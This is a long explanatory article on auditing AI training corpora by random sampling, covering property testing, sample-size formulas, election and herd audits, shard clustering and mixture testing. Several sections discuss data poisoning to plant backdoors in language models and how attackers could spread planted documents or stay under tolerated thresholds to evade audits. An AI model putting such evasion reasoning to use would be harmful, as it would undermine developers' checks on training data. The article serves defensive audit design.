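# Can small audited samples certify the properties of very large AI training corpora?

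## What does it mean to audit a training corpus by sampling?

A training corpus is the full collection of documents, or images paired with text, on which a developer trains an AI model. Its contents shape what the model learns, and they can include private data, harmful material, test questions that later inflate the model's test scores, and documents planted to change the model's behaviour. To audit a corpus is to check whether it has a stated property, such as containing no planted documents or being less than one percent pornography. The largest corpora contain billions of documents, so an auditor may be able to examine only a set of randomly drawn items, called an audited sample.

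Pollsters can estimate public opinion in a country by questioning a thousand or so voters, and the size of the country hardly matters. Some questions about a training corpus can also be answered from a small sample. For others, a sample of a thousand documents can show no problems even when the corpus has them.

### How developers build a corpus

Most text corpora start from a crawl, in which software follows links across the web and saves the pages it finds. Common Crawl, a foundation that gives its archives away, publishes a new crawl about once a month; the October 2026 crawl holds 2.16 billion pages. Few developers explain in detail what they do with this material, but the Allen Institute for AI, a non-profit laboratory, does. *Olmo 3* (2025), its report on a family of language models, includes document counts for almost every step in making a corpus called Dolma 3.

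The developers took 104 of Common Crawl's archives and extracted the readable text from the code of each page, which gave them 252.6 billion documents. They then used simple rules to discard spam and adult sites, texts that were very short or very long, texts full of symbols or repetition, and anything not in English. About 15 percent of the documents, 38.8 billion, remained. Most of those were copies, because crawlers visit the same pages repeatedly and websites copy text from one another. Deduplication removed exact copies, which made up 67 percent of the pool, then near-copies, then long passages that recur across documents, leaving 9.7 billion documents.

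The last step is mixing. The team sorted the web documents into 24 topics and 20 grades of quality, trained many small models on different blends to find which proportions worked best, and added academic papers, computer code, mathematics and encyclopedia articles. They used only part of some sources and repeated others, including code, which went in at about three times its original volume. The finished corpus has 3.87 billion documents and 5.93 trillion tokens (a token is a word or a piece of one), and web pages supply three quarters of the tokens. Someone who read one document a minute, 2,000 hours a year, would need about 32,000 years to read it all.

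Dolma 3 is not especially large. *K2-V2* (2025) describes another open project, which reduced 99 crawl archives to about 6.4 billion documents. The European HPLT project's corpus covers nearly 200 languages. It contains about 30 trillion tokens, according to Oepen, Arefev and colleagues in *HPLT 3.0* (2025), and 29 billion documents, according to HPLT's release announcement. NVIDIA trained its Nemotron 3 Ultra model on 20 trillion tokens. About half of the text in the first phase was web-crawl material, including both filtered pages and synthetic text written by other models, according to *Nemotron 3 Ultra* (2026).

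The sensible collection for an auditor to sample is the final training mix, including repeats. Only about one in eighty of the web documents that the Dolma 3 team extracted reached the final mix, so a sample of the raw crawl would mostly contain text that the model was never trained on. Repeats matter because a source that the developers include several times can make up a much larger share of the training text than of the distinct documents.

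### The audit as a game

Describing the audit as a game makes its assumptions explicit. An owner fixes a corpus of N items, which either has the property in question or lacks it. The auditor receives n items drawn at random, with every item equally likely to be selected. The auditor then applies a detector, which can be any person, rule or classifier that decides whether an item is of the kind sought, and accepts or rejects the corpus.

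An auditor can wrongly accept a corpus that lacks the property or wrongly reject one that has it. The probability of each error needs a limit, because an auditor who rejected every corpus would never wrongly accept one, but the audit would be useless. Certifying a property means accepting the corpus under a rule that keeps the probability of wrong acceptance below a stated bound.

Suppose the bound is 5 percent. If the corpus lacks the property, then whatever else it contains, at most 5 in 100 random samples would lead the auditor to accept it. The probability that a certified corpus is clean also depends on how common bad corpora are, which can't be learned from a sample of one corpus, so it need not be 95 percent.

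The corpus must also be fixed before the sample is drawn. The bound holds even if the owner, or an attacker who can slip documents into the owner's sources, knows the auditor's method and acts on it, as long as neither can predict which items will be drawn. It does not hold if the owner chooses the sample or can swap documents after seeing it.

*On Sample-Based Testers* (Goldreich and Ron, 2015) studies procedures that, like an auditor who samples, receive random items and cannot choose which ones to examine. Most theoretical work lets the procedure request the item at any position. This helps little in a corpus whose order carries no meaning, because an item's position gives no clue to its content. However, an auditor who can search the whole corpus for a phrase has an ability that random sampling does not provide.

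### Present, prevalent, absent

Discussions of audits often conflate three claims that need different evidence. The easiest to prove is that something is present in the corpus. One confirmed example is enough, and it can come from a search tool rather than a random sample. A claim about prevalence, the share of items that are of a given kind, does need a random sample, and the estimate should be reported as a range. The hardest to prove is that nothing of the kind is present, because that claim covers all N items and no sample short of nearly the whole corpus can establish it.

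A clean sample therefore supports only a claim about prevalence, that any such content is probably rare. When N is large, rare content can still amount to many documents. Oepen and colleagues had native or fluent speakers read random documents from HPLT 3.0, and for pornography in the Czech part they give a 95 percent confidence interval of 0 to 1 percent. The Czech part has 107 million documents, so the upper bound allows for about a million pornographic ones.

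### What auditors ask about

The HPLT inspection is a typical audit that estimates what share of a corpus has some property. For each of 23 languages, readers checked between 50 and 1,000 documents, 348 on average, and marked four kinds of defect. They found that between 66 and 75 percent of the Bosnian part was in the wrong language, mostly Serbian. A few hundred documents are enough to detect a defect this common. The readers' judgment was the weaker point. Of two people who read Czech documents, one marked 34 percent of the text as unnatural and the other 1 percent.

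Other audits look for items so rare that a small sample will probably contain none. The most worrying case is poisoning, in which someone deliberately places documents in the training data. The aim may be to install a backdoor, a behaviour that the model shows only when its input contains a particular trigger. Donaghy, Wilcox and colleagues (2026) warn in *OPEN-1B*, a report on a model built for outside checking, that a few data points can be enough to add a backdoor. If an attacker planted 300 documents in a corpus the size of Dolma 3, an auditor who read 1,000 random documents would find one of them in about 1 of every 13,000 audits.

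Other questions concern relations between documents, where no single document is at fault. Duplication is the plainest example. If every text in a corpus of 3.87 billion documents occurred exactly twice, half the corpus would be redundant, but only about one in 7,700 samples of 1,000 documents would contain a matching pair. The Olmo developers found the 67 percent of exact copies in their pool by computing a short fingerprint of every document and comparing all the fingerprints.

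Contamination is the presence in training data of questions later used to evaluate the model, so it depends on a test set outside the corpus as well as on the corpus itself. *Think Twice* (2026) reports that the developers of the Metis-1.6 language models checked every file of their corpus against their evaluation tests, looking for shared runs of 13 consecutive tokens or words. An auditor who has the test questions can judge each sampled document by itself, so checking for contamination becomes a search for rare items. Duplicates are harder to detect from a sample because the other copy is usually outside it.

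### Property testing and the share it tolerates

In computer science, property testing is the theory of how to decide whether a huge object has some property by looking at a small part of it. Raskhodnikova's lecture course *Sublinear Algorithms* introduces it with a list of zeros and ones that should be all zeros. Each position can stand for a document, with 0 for harmless and 1 for bad. Being certain that the list is all zeros requires reading all of it, because a single 1 could be anywhere. Even catching a lone 1 two times out of three requires looking at two thirds of the positions.

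The problem becomes easier if the reader only has to distinguish a list of all zeros from one in which at least a share ε of the entries are ones. For lists in between, either answer is acceptable. The reader then needs to check only 2/ε random positions, rejecting the list if any of them holds a 1 and accepting it otherwise. A list of all zeros always passes. If at least a share ε of the entries are ones, each check misses them with probability at most 1 − ε, and all the checks miss them with probability at most (1 − ε)^(2/ε), which is less than 14 percent. When ε is 1 percent, the reader checks 200 positions, whether the list has a thousand entries or a trillion, because neither the number of checks nor the error bound depends on the list's length, N.

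*Notes for the first lecture in a course on Property Testing* (Goldreich, 2016) gives a general definition of the same form. An object is ε-far from a property if at least a fraction ε of it would have to change for it to have the property. A tester must accept any object that has the property, and reject any object that is ε-far from it, with probability at least 2/3 in each case. The 2/3 is a convention. Repeating the test and taking the majority verdict quickly reduces the error, and anyone certifying a corpus would want to do so. A tester that never rejects an object with the property, like the one for the list, has one-sided error.

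The definition ignores borderline cases because an exact answer would usually require reading everything. Goldreich shows that this also applies when the question is about proportions, such as whether a list contains more ones than zeros. Lists that just pass and lists that just fail can differ in a single position, and any method that tells all such lists apart with reasonable reliability must read a fixed fraction of the list, however long it is. If the method may ignore near-ties, the number of positions it must read depends only on ε.

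Whether a corpus auditor can also tolerate a small share of bad documents depends on what those documents contain. Goldreich describes several situations in which such tolerance does no harm. In one, an object close to having the property is almost as useful as one that has it. This is plausible for garbled pages or stray documents in the wrong language, but it fails for poisoning. If ε is one in a million, the auditor already needs a sample of two million documents. A corpus the size of Dolma 3 could still hold more than 3,800 planted documents without being ε-far from clean, and a backdoor may need only a few.

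Borderline cases also do no harm if every object tested is either perfect or very bad. That is a reasonable hope when defects are accidental, but attackers make it unlikely to hold, because they have every reason to stay within the share of defects that the test tolerates. Even for poisoning, a test is still useful as a quick first check, since a sample that happens to contain planted documents makes a full scan unnecessary.

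The problem is that property testing measures distance by how many documents would have to change and ignores the harm each one does, so a mangled cookie notice counts as much as a working backdoor document. Property testing is about global features, and Goldreich himself puts the search for tiny, rare pieces of information at the opposite extreme of data analysis.

### Who audits, and what they can see

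Developers are best placed to audit a corpus because they have all of it, including the material their filters discarded, and can run software over the whole thing, as the Olmo and Metis teams did. A company that buys access to a model usually sees the model's answers and whatever documentation comes with the contract. Outside researchers see what the developer has released. Regulators see the same, unless the law or the developer gives them access to the files.

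How much of a corpus an auditor can sample varies a great deal. Donaghy and colleagues distinguish closed models, which outsiders can only query, from open-weight models, whose trained parameters anyone can download, and open-source models such as Olmo, which come with their data and training recipe. Open-weight models may be released without their data. *From Tokens To Agents* (2026), a guide to language models for researchers, says that developers who keep a corpus private usually still share its end date, number of tokens and main sources. An auditor can use these details to guess roughly how large N is, but cannot draw any items from the corpus. NVIDIA has published some of the datasets that went into Nemotron 3 Ultra, including 173 billion tokens of code, and a random sample from those datasets supports conclusions only about them.

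Even when a corpus is released in full, outsiders can doubt that it is the one that trained the model. Retraining the model doesn't settle the question, because different hardware adds numbers in a different order and so rounds them differently, which means an honest rerun produces a slightly different model. Donaghy and colleagues removed this obstacle for a model of 1.6 billion parameters by fixing the order of every operation. They also published the full pretraining dataset, so anyone can replay a single training step on ordinary hardware and compare the result bit for bit. Replaying the entire run on one machine is infeasible, so they want many independent auditors to divide the steps among themselves. For most other models, an auditor who receives a sample has to take the owner's word that it came from the corpus used in training.

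## How many documents must an auditor read to rule out rare ones?

An auditor can do everything right and still miss rare documents because the sample happens to contain none. To isolate that risk, suppose that the sample comes from the corpus used in training and that the auditor recognises every bad document in it. Real detectors make mistakes, and one that overlooks bad documents increases the number the auditor must read.

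### When a fixed share of the corpus is bad

If the prevalence of bad documents is ε, then n independent draws all miss them with probability (1 − ε)^n, as in Raskhodnikova's list of zeros and ones. The auditor wants this to be at most δ, the accepted risk of a miss. Taking logarithms turns the condition (1 − ε)^n ≤ δ into

n ≥ ln(1/δ) / (−ln(1 − ε)).

The denominator is at least ε, and is almost equal to ε when ε is small. So ln(1/δ)/ε draws are always enough, and for rare items this is only slightly more than the minimum.

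If δ is 5 percent, ln(1/δ) is 2.996 and the auditor needs about 3/ε documents. Statisticians call this the rule of three. *On Estimating the Size and Confidence of a Statistical Audit* (Aslam, Popa and Rivest, 2007) states that a sample large enough to contain three bad items on average has a 95 percent chance of containing at least one. Raskhodnikova's tester, with its 2/ε checks, could miss up to 14 percent of the time, and another 1/ε checks lower that to 5 percent. For 99 percent confidence the auditor needs 4.6/ε documents, and for 99.9 percent 6.9/ε. Going from 95 to 99.9 percent confidence therefore slightly more than doubles the reading, while looking for something ten times rarer multiplies it by ten.

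Doctors use the rule in the other direction. Eypasch, Lefering and colleagues (1995), in *Probability of adverse events that have not yet occurred*, remind surgeons that a complication they have not seen in n operations may have a risk as high as 3/n, so 100 operations without the complication are compatible with a risk of 3 percent.

If an auditor draws 10,000 documents from a corpus of a billion and finds nothing wrong, then by the rule of three up to 0.03 percent of the corpus, or 300,000 documents, could still be bad. A corpus with that many bad documents would pass this audit about one time in twenty. To lower that limit to 3,000, the auditor would need to read a million documents and find none bad, which would take one person more than eight working years at a document a minute.

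Auditors can find common defects by reading far fewer documents. *Auditing Chinese Web-scale Corpora via Sampled BPE Token Statistics* (2026) measured adult, gambling and other junk text in the Chinese parts of eleven open corpora, and found that its combined share ranged from 0.5 percent in WuDao to 83 percent in OSCAR. A defect in 0.5 percent of documents has a 95 percent chance of appearing in a random sample of 600. Sampling can cut the time to audit a terabyte of text from months to hours, according to the same study.

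No procedure can remove the factor 1/ε from the number of draws needed, as Goldreich and Ron show in a short argument within a proof about a different property. Suppose an object has the property, and a share 2ε of it is then altered. A tester that never hits the altered part gets the same results as before, so it has to accept. Each draw hits that part with probability 2ε, so n draws hit it with probability at most 2εn. A tester that makes 1/(10ε) draws therefore misses the altered part at least 80 percent of the time.

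### When a fixed number of documents is bad

If an attacker plants a fixed number of documents, k, in a corpus of N documents, their prevalence is k/N. By the rule of three, an auditor must read 3N/k documents to rule them out, so the required sample grows in proportion to the corpus. An auditor looking for 250 documents must read ten times as much when the corpus is ten times larger, whereas the size of the country hardly mattered for the pollster.

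When the sample is a sizeable part of the corpus, the auditor should not draw the same document twice, and the exact formula changes a little. There are C(N, n) ways to choose n documents out of N, and C(N − k, n) of them avoid all the bad ones. The miss probability is therefore

C(N − k, n) / C(N, n).

A simpler form comes from an observation by Aslam and colleagues that the bad items and the audited items can change places. Think of the auditor's n documents as fixed and the k bad ones as falling on the corpus at random. The first lands outside the auditor's sample with probability 1 − n/N, the second with a very slightly smaller probability because one outside place has gone, and so on. The product is just under (1 − n/N)^k. Setting this equal to δ gives the share of the corpus that the auditor must read:

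n/N = 1 − δ^(1/k).

The table gives this share at 95 percent confidence and the number of documents it represents in a corpus of one billion documents and in Dolma 3, which has 3.87 billion. The last column gives the time one person would need for Dolma 3 at the pace above.

| Bad documents (k) | Share to read | Out of 1 billion | Out of 3.87 billion | Years for one reader |
|---|---|---|---|---|
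| 1 | 95% | 950 million | 3.68 billion | 31,000 |
| 10 | 25.9% | 259 million | 1.00 billion | 8,300 |
| 250 | 1.19% | 11.9 million | 46.1 million | 380 |
| 10,000 | 0.030% | 300,000 | 1.16 million | 10 |

The row for 250 matters most, because researchers have planted working backdoors in experiments with about that many documents. The sample in that row is only 1.2 percent of the corpus, but at 46 million documents it is too large for any team of human readers. Software could read that many, but a detector efficient enough to do so could probably run on the whole corpus, which is only 84 times as large. Sampling is most useful when reading each document takes a lot of time or money, as it does with human experts or a slow, expensive model, but neither could feasibly read 46 million documents.

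### Why choosing what to read does not help

Suppose an attacker overwrites k documents at random positions in a clean corpus of N documents, and nothing outside a bad document, including other documents, labels and file names, helps reveal where it is. Then every strategy that reads n documents has the same probability of missing all k, C(N − k, n)/C(N, n), even if the auditor uses each document to decide which one to open next.

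To prove this, suppose the auditor makes any random choices the strategy requires before starting. On the clean corpus, the strategy then opens a fixed set S of n positions. On the corpus with the planted documents, the same choices lead the auditor to open the same positions until a bad document turns up, because everything read before then is identical to the clean run. The auditor therefore misses all the bad documents exactly when none of the k random positions lies in S. This happens with probability C(N − n, k)/C(N, k), which equals C(N − k, n)/C(N, n). The probability depends only on the size of S, which is always n, so it is the same for every set of random choices and therefore also on average.

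Allowing the auditor to reject some corpora at random, without having found anything, hardly reduces the reading required. If the auditor accepts clean corpora at least 95 percent of the time, the chance of accepting a corpus with planted documents is at least 0.95 times the chance of missing them all. Keeping wrong acceptances to 5 percent therefore still requires a miss probability of at most 5.3 percent. For 250 planted documents, the share of the corpus the auditor must read falls only from 1.19 to 1.17 percent.

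The proof averages the miss probability over random placements of the attacker's documents. For any auditing strategy, at least one placement has a miss probability at least as high as this average. A uniformly random sample has the same miss probability for every placement, so no other strategy can offer a better guarantee.

Goldreich uses the same device in his proof about exact majority, so the proof also covers algorithms that choose each entry based on earlier ones. Goldreich and Ron prove a more general result for all properties that do not depend on the order of the items. Any tester that picks its own positions can be run on a randomly shuffled copy of the object. Shuffling leaves the property and the distance from it unchanged, but the tester now gets a random item at every position it reads. If the tester needs q items, and q is less than half of N, then 3q random draws will almost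 always include q distinct items, even if the draws can repeat. For such properties, choosing which items to read therefore reduces the number needed by at most a constant factor.

### What an index, metadata or a score can add

The proof makes two assumptions that can fail in real audits: that the auditor learns about a document only by reading it, and that bad documents are no more likely in one identifiable part of the corpus than in another.

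The first assumption fails when the auditor has a search index, because software has already processed every document and the result of one query depends on all N of them. An auditor who knows a phrase from the planted documents can find every document that contains it with a single search, whether there are ten or ten thousand. If the auditor doesn't know the attacker's wording, the index doesn't help, and the auditor must go back to reading documents at random.

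Metadata, such as a page's web address or crawl date, breaks the second assumption if bad documents tend to come from particular places. Suppose the auditor knows that any planted documents must lie in a certain 1 percent of a billion-document corpus. To find at least one of 250, the auditor must then read 1.2 percent of ten million documents, or about 119,000 instead of 11.9 million. *Can an Agent Debug a Web Corpus?* (2026) gives an AI agent eleven tools for auditing the Slovak part of FineWeb2, a multilingual web corpus. Each document the agent reads uses up one unit of a fixed budget, but it can count documents by their metadata or list their most common websites without using any. Searching by metadata suits defects that come from a careless filter or a bad source, but an attacker who knows that auditors look at websites and dates can spread the planted documents over ordinary-looking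 ones.

Scoring every document with a classifier that takes little compute also partly breaks the first assumption, because the score is a hint about a document that nobody has read. Suppose that a classifier reliably puts half of the 250 planted documents among its top-scoring 1 percent. The auditor then has 125 documents to find among ten million, and reading about 237,000 of them is enough. This reduction depends on the classifier being reliable. *Synthetic Persona Pretraining* (2026) describes a classifier that scored a pool of about 1.15 trillion tokens from Dolma 3 and rated 4.7 percent of the distinct documents harmful. Of 975 documents that it predicted to be severe, an audit confirmed 2.7 percent and found 61 percent benign, including spam, source code and chemical safety data sheets. The audit covered only documents that the classifier had rated harmful, so it does not show how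 many harmful ones the classifier missed. Any that it missed are in the other 95 percent of the pool, where the auditor has no hint and the original bound applies.

### Acceptance sampling and election audits

Manufacturers faced the same problem long before language models existed. In acceptance sampling, a buyer inspects a random sample from a batch and accepts the batch if the sample contains no more than a set number of defective items. Aslam and colleagues point to the tables that Dodge and Romig developed in the 1930s and published in 1940, which generalise the simpler rule of accepting a batch only if its sample has no defects.

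The number of bad documents allowed in the sample matters for corpora too. With a limit of zero, the auditor needs to read only 3/ε documents, but a nearly clean corpus, with a true prevalence one tenth of ε, fails 26 percent of the time. If the auditor allows one bad document, the sample has to grow to 4.7/ε, but the same corpus fails only 8 percent of the time. The larger sample may well be worth reading when the audit is for garbled text. For poisoning, zero is the sensible limit, because one confirmed document is reason enough to search the whole corpus.

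Election audits are closer to the poisoning case, because they assume an opponent who wants to escape notice. Officials choose some precincts at random, count their paper ballots by hand and compare the result with the electronic count. Aslam and colleagues wanted a formula that an official could work out on a pocket calculator. For N precincts, of which b are corrupt, and a confidence level c, they recommend auditing

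(N − (b − 1)/2) × (1 − (1 − c)^(1/b))

precincts, rounded up. This is the share in the table above, with a small correction. The bad items fall one after another on N, then N − 1, then N − 2 remaining places, and N − (b − 1)/2 is the average of those numbers. The authors prove that the formula never gives too small a sample, and at confidence levels up to 99.75 percent never one that is more than 3 too large. In their tests on up to 10,000 items it was never more than one too large. Rivest (2006), in *On Estimating the Size of a Statistical Audit*, had earlier proposed N(1 − e^(−3/b)) for 95 percent confidence, which is nearly the same without the correction.

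The number b comes from the margin of victory. Moving more than about 20 percent of the votes in one precinct would attract attention, so a cheat must corrupt at least 2.5 percent of the precincts to overturn a margin of 1 percent. In a county with 400 precincts, that is 10 precincts, and the formula gives a sample of 103. The rule of three, which allows for repeated draws, would give 120. Some US states, including California, instead required an audit of a fixed share, such as 1 percent. In this county, auditing 1 percent would mean checking four precincts, which would expose the fraud about one time in ten. Aslam and colleagues calculate that a 1 percent sample is adequate only if there are at least 300 bad items. The same threshold applies to a corpus of any size, though for Dolma 3 a 1 percent sample is 39 million documents.

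They also consider an election in which the losing candidate may pick some precincts to audit. They advise letting the candidate choose first, then drawing a random sample from the remaining precincts that is large enough to reach the full confidence level by itself. The candidate's choices don't count toward that level, because nobody knows how good they are. A corpus auditor with a list of suspicious websites, or a classifier of unknown quality, could likewise check the suspected documents first and then draw a full random sample from the rest. If the first check finds nothing, the random sample still provides the guarantee.

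Vets use the same formula to check herds. In an example from LibreTexts' *Sampling to Detect Disease*, a vet who wants to be 95 percent sure of finding a disease that affects 10 pigs in a herd of 1,000 must test 258 of them. To prove that no pig in a herd of 5,000 has the disease, the vet would have to test virtually every one. According to the textbook, the smaller sample is justified because infections spread, so an infected herd will usually have several cases. *More Information about the Animal and Premises Sample Size Tables*, from the US government's animal health service (APHIS), uses a version of the formula that allows for tests that miss sick animals.

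Vets and election officials both have a reason to ignore very small numbers of bad items, because one sick pig soon infects others and one corrupt precinct rarely changes a result. An auditor of a training corpus needs a comparable reason before choosing a row of the table, but planted documents do not multiply and a corpus has no margin of victory. The nearest equivalent is the smallest number of documents that makes an attack work, which only experiments can determine.

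### Sampling whole shards

All these calculations assume that the auditor draws documents one at a time from the entire corpus. In practice, developers store a corpus in shards, large files that each hold many thousands of documents, and it is easier to download a few shards and read those. If the documents in a shard resemble one another, perhaps because they come from the same websites, the auditor learns less from the second thousand documents than from the first.

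Statisticians measure the loss by the design effect, which is the variance of an estimate under the sampling method actually used, divided by its variance under simple random sampling with the same number of items. For clusters of equal size m it is approximately

1 + (m − 1)ρ,

a formula that *Estimating Uncertainty in Classifier Performance with Applications to Large Language Models* (2026) credits to Kish's work of 1965. Here ρ is the intraclass correlation, the share of the total variance that lies between clusters. It is about 0 if every shard is a random mixture, and 1 if each shard is either entirely bad or entirely clean. Dividing n by the design effect gives the effective sample size, the number of single draws that would be equally informative.

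Even small clusters can greatly reduce the effective sample. *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove* (2026) applies the formula to safety tests whose prompts are variations on a few templates. With 25 prompts per template and a ρ of 0.1, the design effect is 3.4, and the effective sample is 29 percent of the nominal one. Shards are thousands of times larger than these clusters, so even a tiny ρ greatly reduces the effective sample. Suppose a corpus of a billion documents consists of 10,000 shards of 100,000 documents each, and an auditor reads ten whole shards, a million documents in total, and finds them all clean.

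| Correlation within shards (ρ) | Design effect | Effective sample size | Bad documents still possible at 95% confidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 1,000,000 | 3,000 |
| 0.001 | 101 | 9,900 | 300,000 |
| 0.01 | 1,001 | 1,000 | 3 million |

With a ρ of 0.001, a million documents from ten shards provide no more information than the 10,000 single documents in the earlier example. Larger shards would not help, because as m grows, the effective sample size approaches the number of shards divided by ρ, and only more shards can raise that limit.

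These figures are rough because the design effect describes variance, and *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove* warns that using the effective sample size in the usual formulas for counts is only a first approximation. For planted documents, the exact probability is easy to calculate at two extremes. If 250 of them are scattered at random over the 10,000 shards, ten shards have a 22 percent chance of containing at least one, the same as a million single draws. If all 250 are in one shard, the chance is 10 in 10,000, or 0.1 percent. The auditor cannot tell from a clean sample which case applies, because estimating ρ for bad documents requires having found some.

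How well a shard is mixed depends on how the owner made it. Thrush (2022), in *Questions about using Common Crawl for another Hugging Face project*, asked whether one file would be a uniform sample of a whole crawl, and Sebastian Nagel of Common Crawl answered that it would not. Common Crawl divides each crawl into 100 segments, and its software keeps up to 100 or 200 pages from the same website together in a segment to avoid looking up the site's address and rules again. It then shuffles the pages within each segment and spreads them over many files. A small website may therefore be absent from most segments, and an auditor who downloads files from only one segment will probably never see it. Nagel recommended picking files at random.

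A single segment of a crawl reflects the crawl's common features fairly well but imperfectly. *Improved methodology for longitudinal Web analytics using Common Crawl* (2024) ranked the 100 most frequent pairs of media types in a whole crawl and compared that ranking with the rankings in individual segments. In a few cases, a pair from the top 100 did not occur in a segment at all, even though a segment is about a hundredth of the crawl.

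How much clustering reduces the effective sample size depends on the feature being measured. *The Exceedance Design Effect* (2026) compared drawing whole documents with drawing single sentences from a collection of 946 documents, each with about 15 sentences. Each sentence had a numerical score, and the aim was to estimate how many scores fell below a cutoff. Drawing whole documents reduced the effective sample size by a factor of 3.1 when 20 percent of sentences exceeded the cutoff, 2.1 when 10 percent did, and 1.6 when 5 percent did. The rarer features in that collection were therefore less clustered, which is mildly encouraging, but text planted by an attacker need not follow the same pattern.

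An auditor who cannot avoid clusters should sample many of them and read a little of each. Visokay, Pan and colleagues (2026) did this in *The uneven rise of AI-generated web content* to estimate the share of web pages containing text that AI has written or edited, which they put at about 24 percent in August 2026. From each of 71 crawls, they drew about 20,000 websites and then a few random pages from each site, on average fewer than four. With so few pages per site, even a ρ of 0.1 gives a design effect of only about 1.3. Reading many pages from a few sites would have been risky. When their detector mistook human writing for AI text, the errors tended to fall on the same sites, probably because it was reacting to a site's page template.

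They also divided the websites into six groups by how central they are in the web's link network, and took every site in the most central group, which has only about 900. Simple random sampling would have included almost none of these. Such stratification guarantees that a small group appears in the sample if the auditor can identify its members beforehand, which a careful attacker tries to prevent.

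## Which properties of the corpus as a whole can be checked cheaply?

An auditor who reads 10,000 random documents will probably miss 250 planted ones, but can measure quite accurately how much of the corpus is German, medical or toxic. Some properties of the whole corpus require far larger samples than others. Estimating the share of German text takes a few thousand documents, while estimating the number of distinct texts can require reading a large part of the corpus. This assumes, as before, that the auditor classifies every document correctly.

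### The share of one kind of document

Suppose that a share p of the corpus is toxic and the auditor estimates p by the share of toxic documents among n random ones. Each document counts as 1 if it is toxic and 0 if not, so a single draw has variance p(1 − p) and the average of n draws has variance p(1 − p)/n. In samples of thousands, the estimate follows a bell curve closely and falls within 1.96 standard deviations of the truth 95 percent of the time. The margin of error is therefore

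1.96 × √(p(1 − p)/n).

The product p(1 − p) is at most 1/4, when p is one half, so the margin is at most 0.98/√n. Setting this bound equal to 0.01, or one percentage point, gives n = 98², or 9,604 documents.

The calculation leaves out the size of the corpus, which has almost no effect when the sample is a tiny fraction of it. Sampling without replacement multiplies the variance by 1 − n/N, where n is the number of documents sampled and N is the number in the corpus. *SignalCount* (2026) uses this textbook correction to estimate counts in large databases, but for 9,604 documents from Dolma 3 the factor is 0.9999975. Halving the margin of error takes four times as many documents. HPLT's readers checked an average of 348 documents per language, which gives a margin of up to 5 percentage points. An auditor who reads whole shards must multiply these sample sizes by the design effect to get the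 same margins.

Estimating several shares at once takes only a little more work than estimating one. A sample of 24,000 documents is enough to be 95 percent sure that the estimated shares of all 24 topics in Dolma 3 are within one percentage point of their true values.

A margin of one point is coarse for small shares, though. If 1 percent of the corpus is toxic, 9,604 documents give a margin of 0.2 points, which is a fifth of the share being estimated. Estimating a share p to within a tenth of its value takes about 384(1 − p)/p documents, or 38,000 when p is 1 percent and 3.8 million when it is 0.01 percent. Rarer items require larger samples, as they do when the auditor only wants to find one example.

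### Checking a declared mixture

Developers sometimes publish the mixture of their corpus, meaning the share of documents that comes from each of k categories, such as websites. (In the previous section, k was the number of bad documents.) With a million websites, the average share is one ten-thousandth of a percent, so knowing each share to within a percentage point is useless. A better measure is the total variation distance between the true and declared mixtures, which is half the sum of the absolute differences between their shares. This equals the share of documents that would have to change category for the declaration to be true, so "ε-far" means the same as before.

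The auditor could try to learn the whole mixture. The estimate for a category with share p is typically off by about √(p/n). These errors add up to at most √(k/n) over all k categories. The distance between the estimated and true mixtures is half the total error, so it is at most about ε when n is k/(4ε²). Theorists leave out constants such as the 4 and write k/ε², which is 100 million documents for a million categories and an ε of 0.1.

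Checking whether the declaration is true takes far fewer documents. *A Survey on Distribution Testing* (Canonne, 2020) reviews tests that accept a corpus that matches the declaration and reject one that is ε-far from it. These tests need about √k/ε² documents, or 100,000 in the same example, which is a thousandth of the number needed to learn the mixture.

The simplest case is a declaration that all k categories are equally large. The auditor counts collisions, which are pairs of sampled documents from the same category. If the declaration is true, two random documents collide with probability 1/k. Any unevenness raises this probability, and in a corpus that is ε-far from even it is at least (1 + 4ε²)/k. A sample of 100,000 documents contains about 5 billion pairs, so with a million categories the auditor expects 5,000 collisions if the declaration is true and at least 5,200 if the corpus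 is 0.1-far from it. The standard deviation of the count is about 70, so an auditor who rejects the corpus when there are more than 5,100 collisions will be wrong at most about 8 percent of the time. The usual chi-squared test would not work here because it needs several documents in each category, and about nine in ten categories do not appear in the sample.

Goldreich and Ron proposed this collision test in 2000. *Collision-based Testers are Optimal for Uniformity and Closeness* (2016) proves that no other test can reduce the number of documents needed by more than a constant factor.

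The √k comes from the birthday problem. A corpus spread evenly over a million websites is at distance 0.5, which is very large, from one spread evenly over a random half of them. But a sample of 100 documents from either corpus has at least a 99 percent chance of containing no two from the same website. Without a repeat, the auditor cannot tell which corpus the sample came from, because any set of 100 websites is equally likely in both cases. Repeats become likely only when the sample size approaches √k, which is 1,000 here.

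Smaller differences take more documents to detect because they produce fewer extra collisions. An even corpus gives about n²/2k collisions, and the count varies randomly by about the square root of that, n/√(2k). The extra collisions are a fraction 4ε² of the total, so they exceed this variation only when n reaches roughly √k/ε².

Real mixtures are uneven, but Goldreich showed how to turn any declared mixture into an even one with only a constant-factor increase in the sample. The auditor divides each category into slots of equal declared size. A category with a declared share of 3 percent becomes three slots of 1 percent, and the auditor assigns each document sampled from it to one of the three at random. If the declaration is true, a sampled document is equally likely to land in any slot.

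Some mixtures can be checked with fewer samples than √k/ε², which is the number needed for the hardest mixture. Canonne gives a more precise formula that depends on the declared shares. Suppose website sizes follow Zipf's law, so that the second-largest site has half as many documents as the largest, the third-largest has a third as many, and so on. By this formula, a mixture of a million such sites needs about a third as many samples as a mixture of a million equally large sites.

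An auditor without a declaration may still want to know whether two collections have the same mixture, such as a dataset that a developer has published and the one used in training. The auditor must then sample about k^(2/3)/ε^(4/3) or √k/ε² documents, whichever is larger, from each collection. In the running example, that is 215,000 documents from each. *Optimal Algorithms for Testing Closeness of Discrete Distributions* (2013) describes a test that needs only this many. Comparing two collections is harder than checking a declaration because the auditor does not know in advance which categories are large, and so does not know how many collisions to expect.

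### When the declaration is only roughly right

Developers round their figures and occasionally assign a page to the wrong website. An exact match is therefore too much to ask, and the tests above promise nothing about a corpus that is close to the declared mixture but differs slightly from it. A tolerant test must accept any corpus within a distance ε₁ of the declaration and reject any that is at least ε₂ away. Canonne, Jain and colleagues (2021), in *The Price of Tolerance in Distribution Testing*, show that this takes about

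√k/ε₂² + (k/log k) × max(r, r²), where r = ε₁/ε₂²,

documents. Their own test may need up to log k times as many for the second term, a factor of about 14 for a million categories.

With ε₂ at 0.1, tolerating a mismatch in 0.1 percent of documents raises the number only from 100,000 to 107,000. Tolerating 1 percent raises it to 172,000, and tolerating 5 percent raises it to 1.9 million. An auditor can therefore allow for clerical errors with a small increase in the number, but allowing for a declaration half as wrong as the auditor is willing to accept requires a much larger one.

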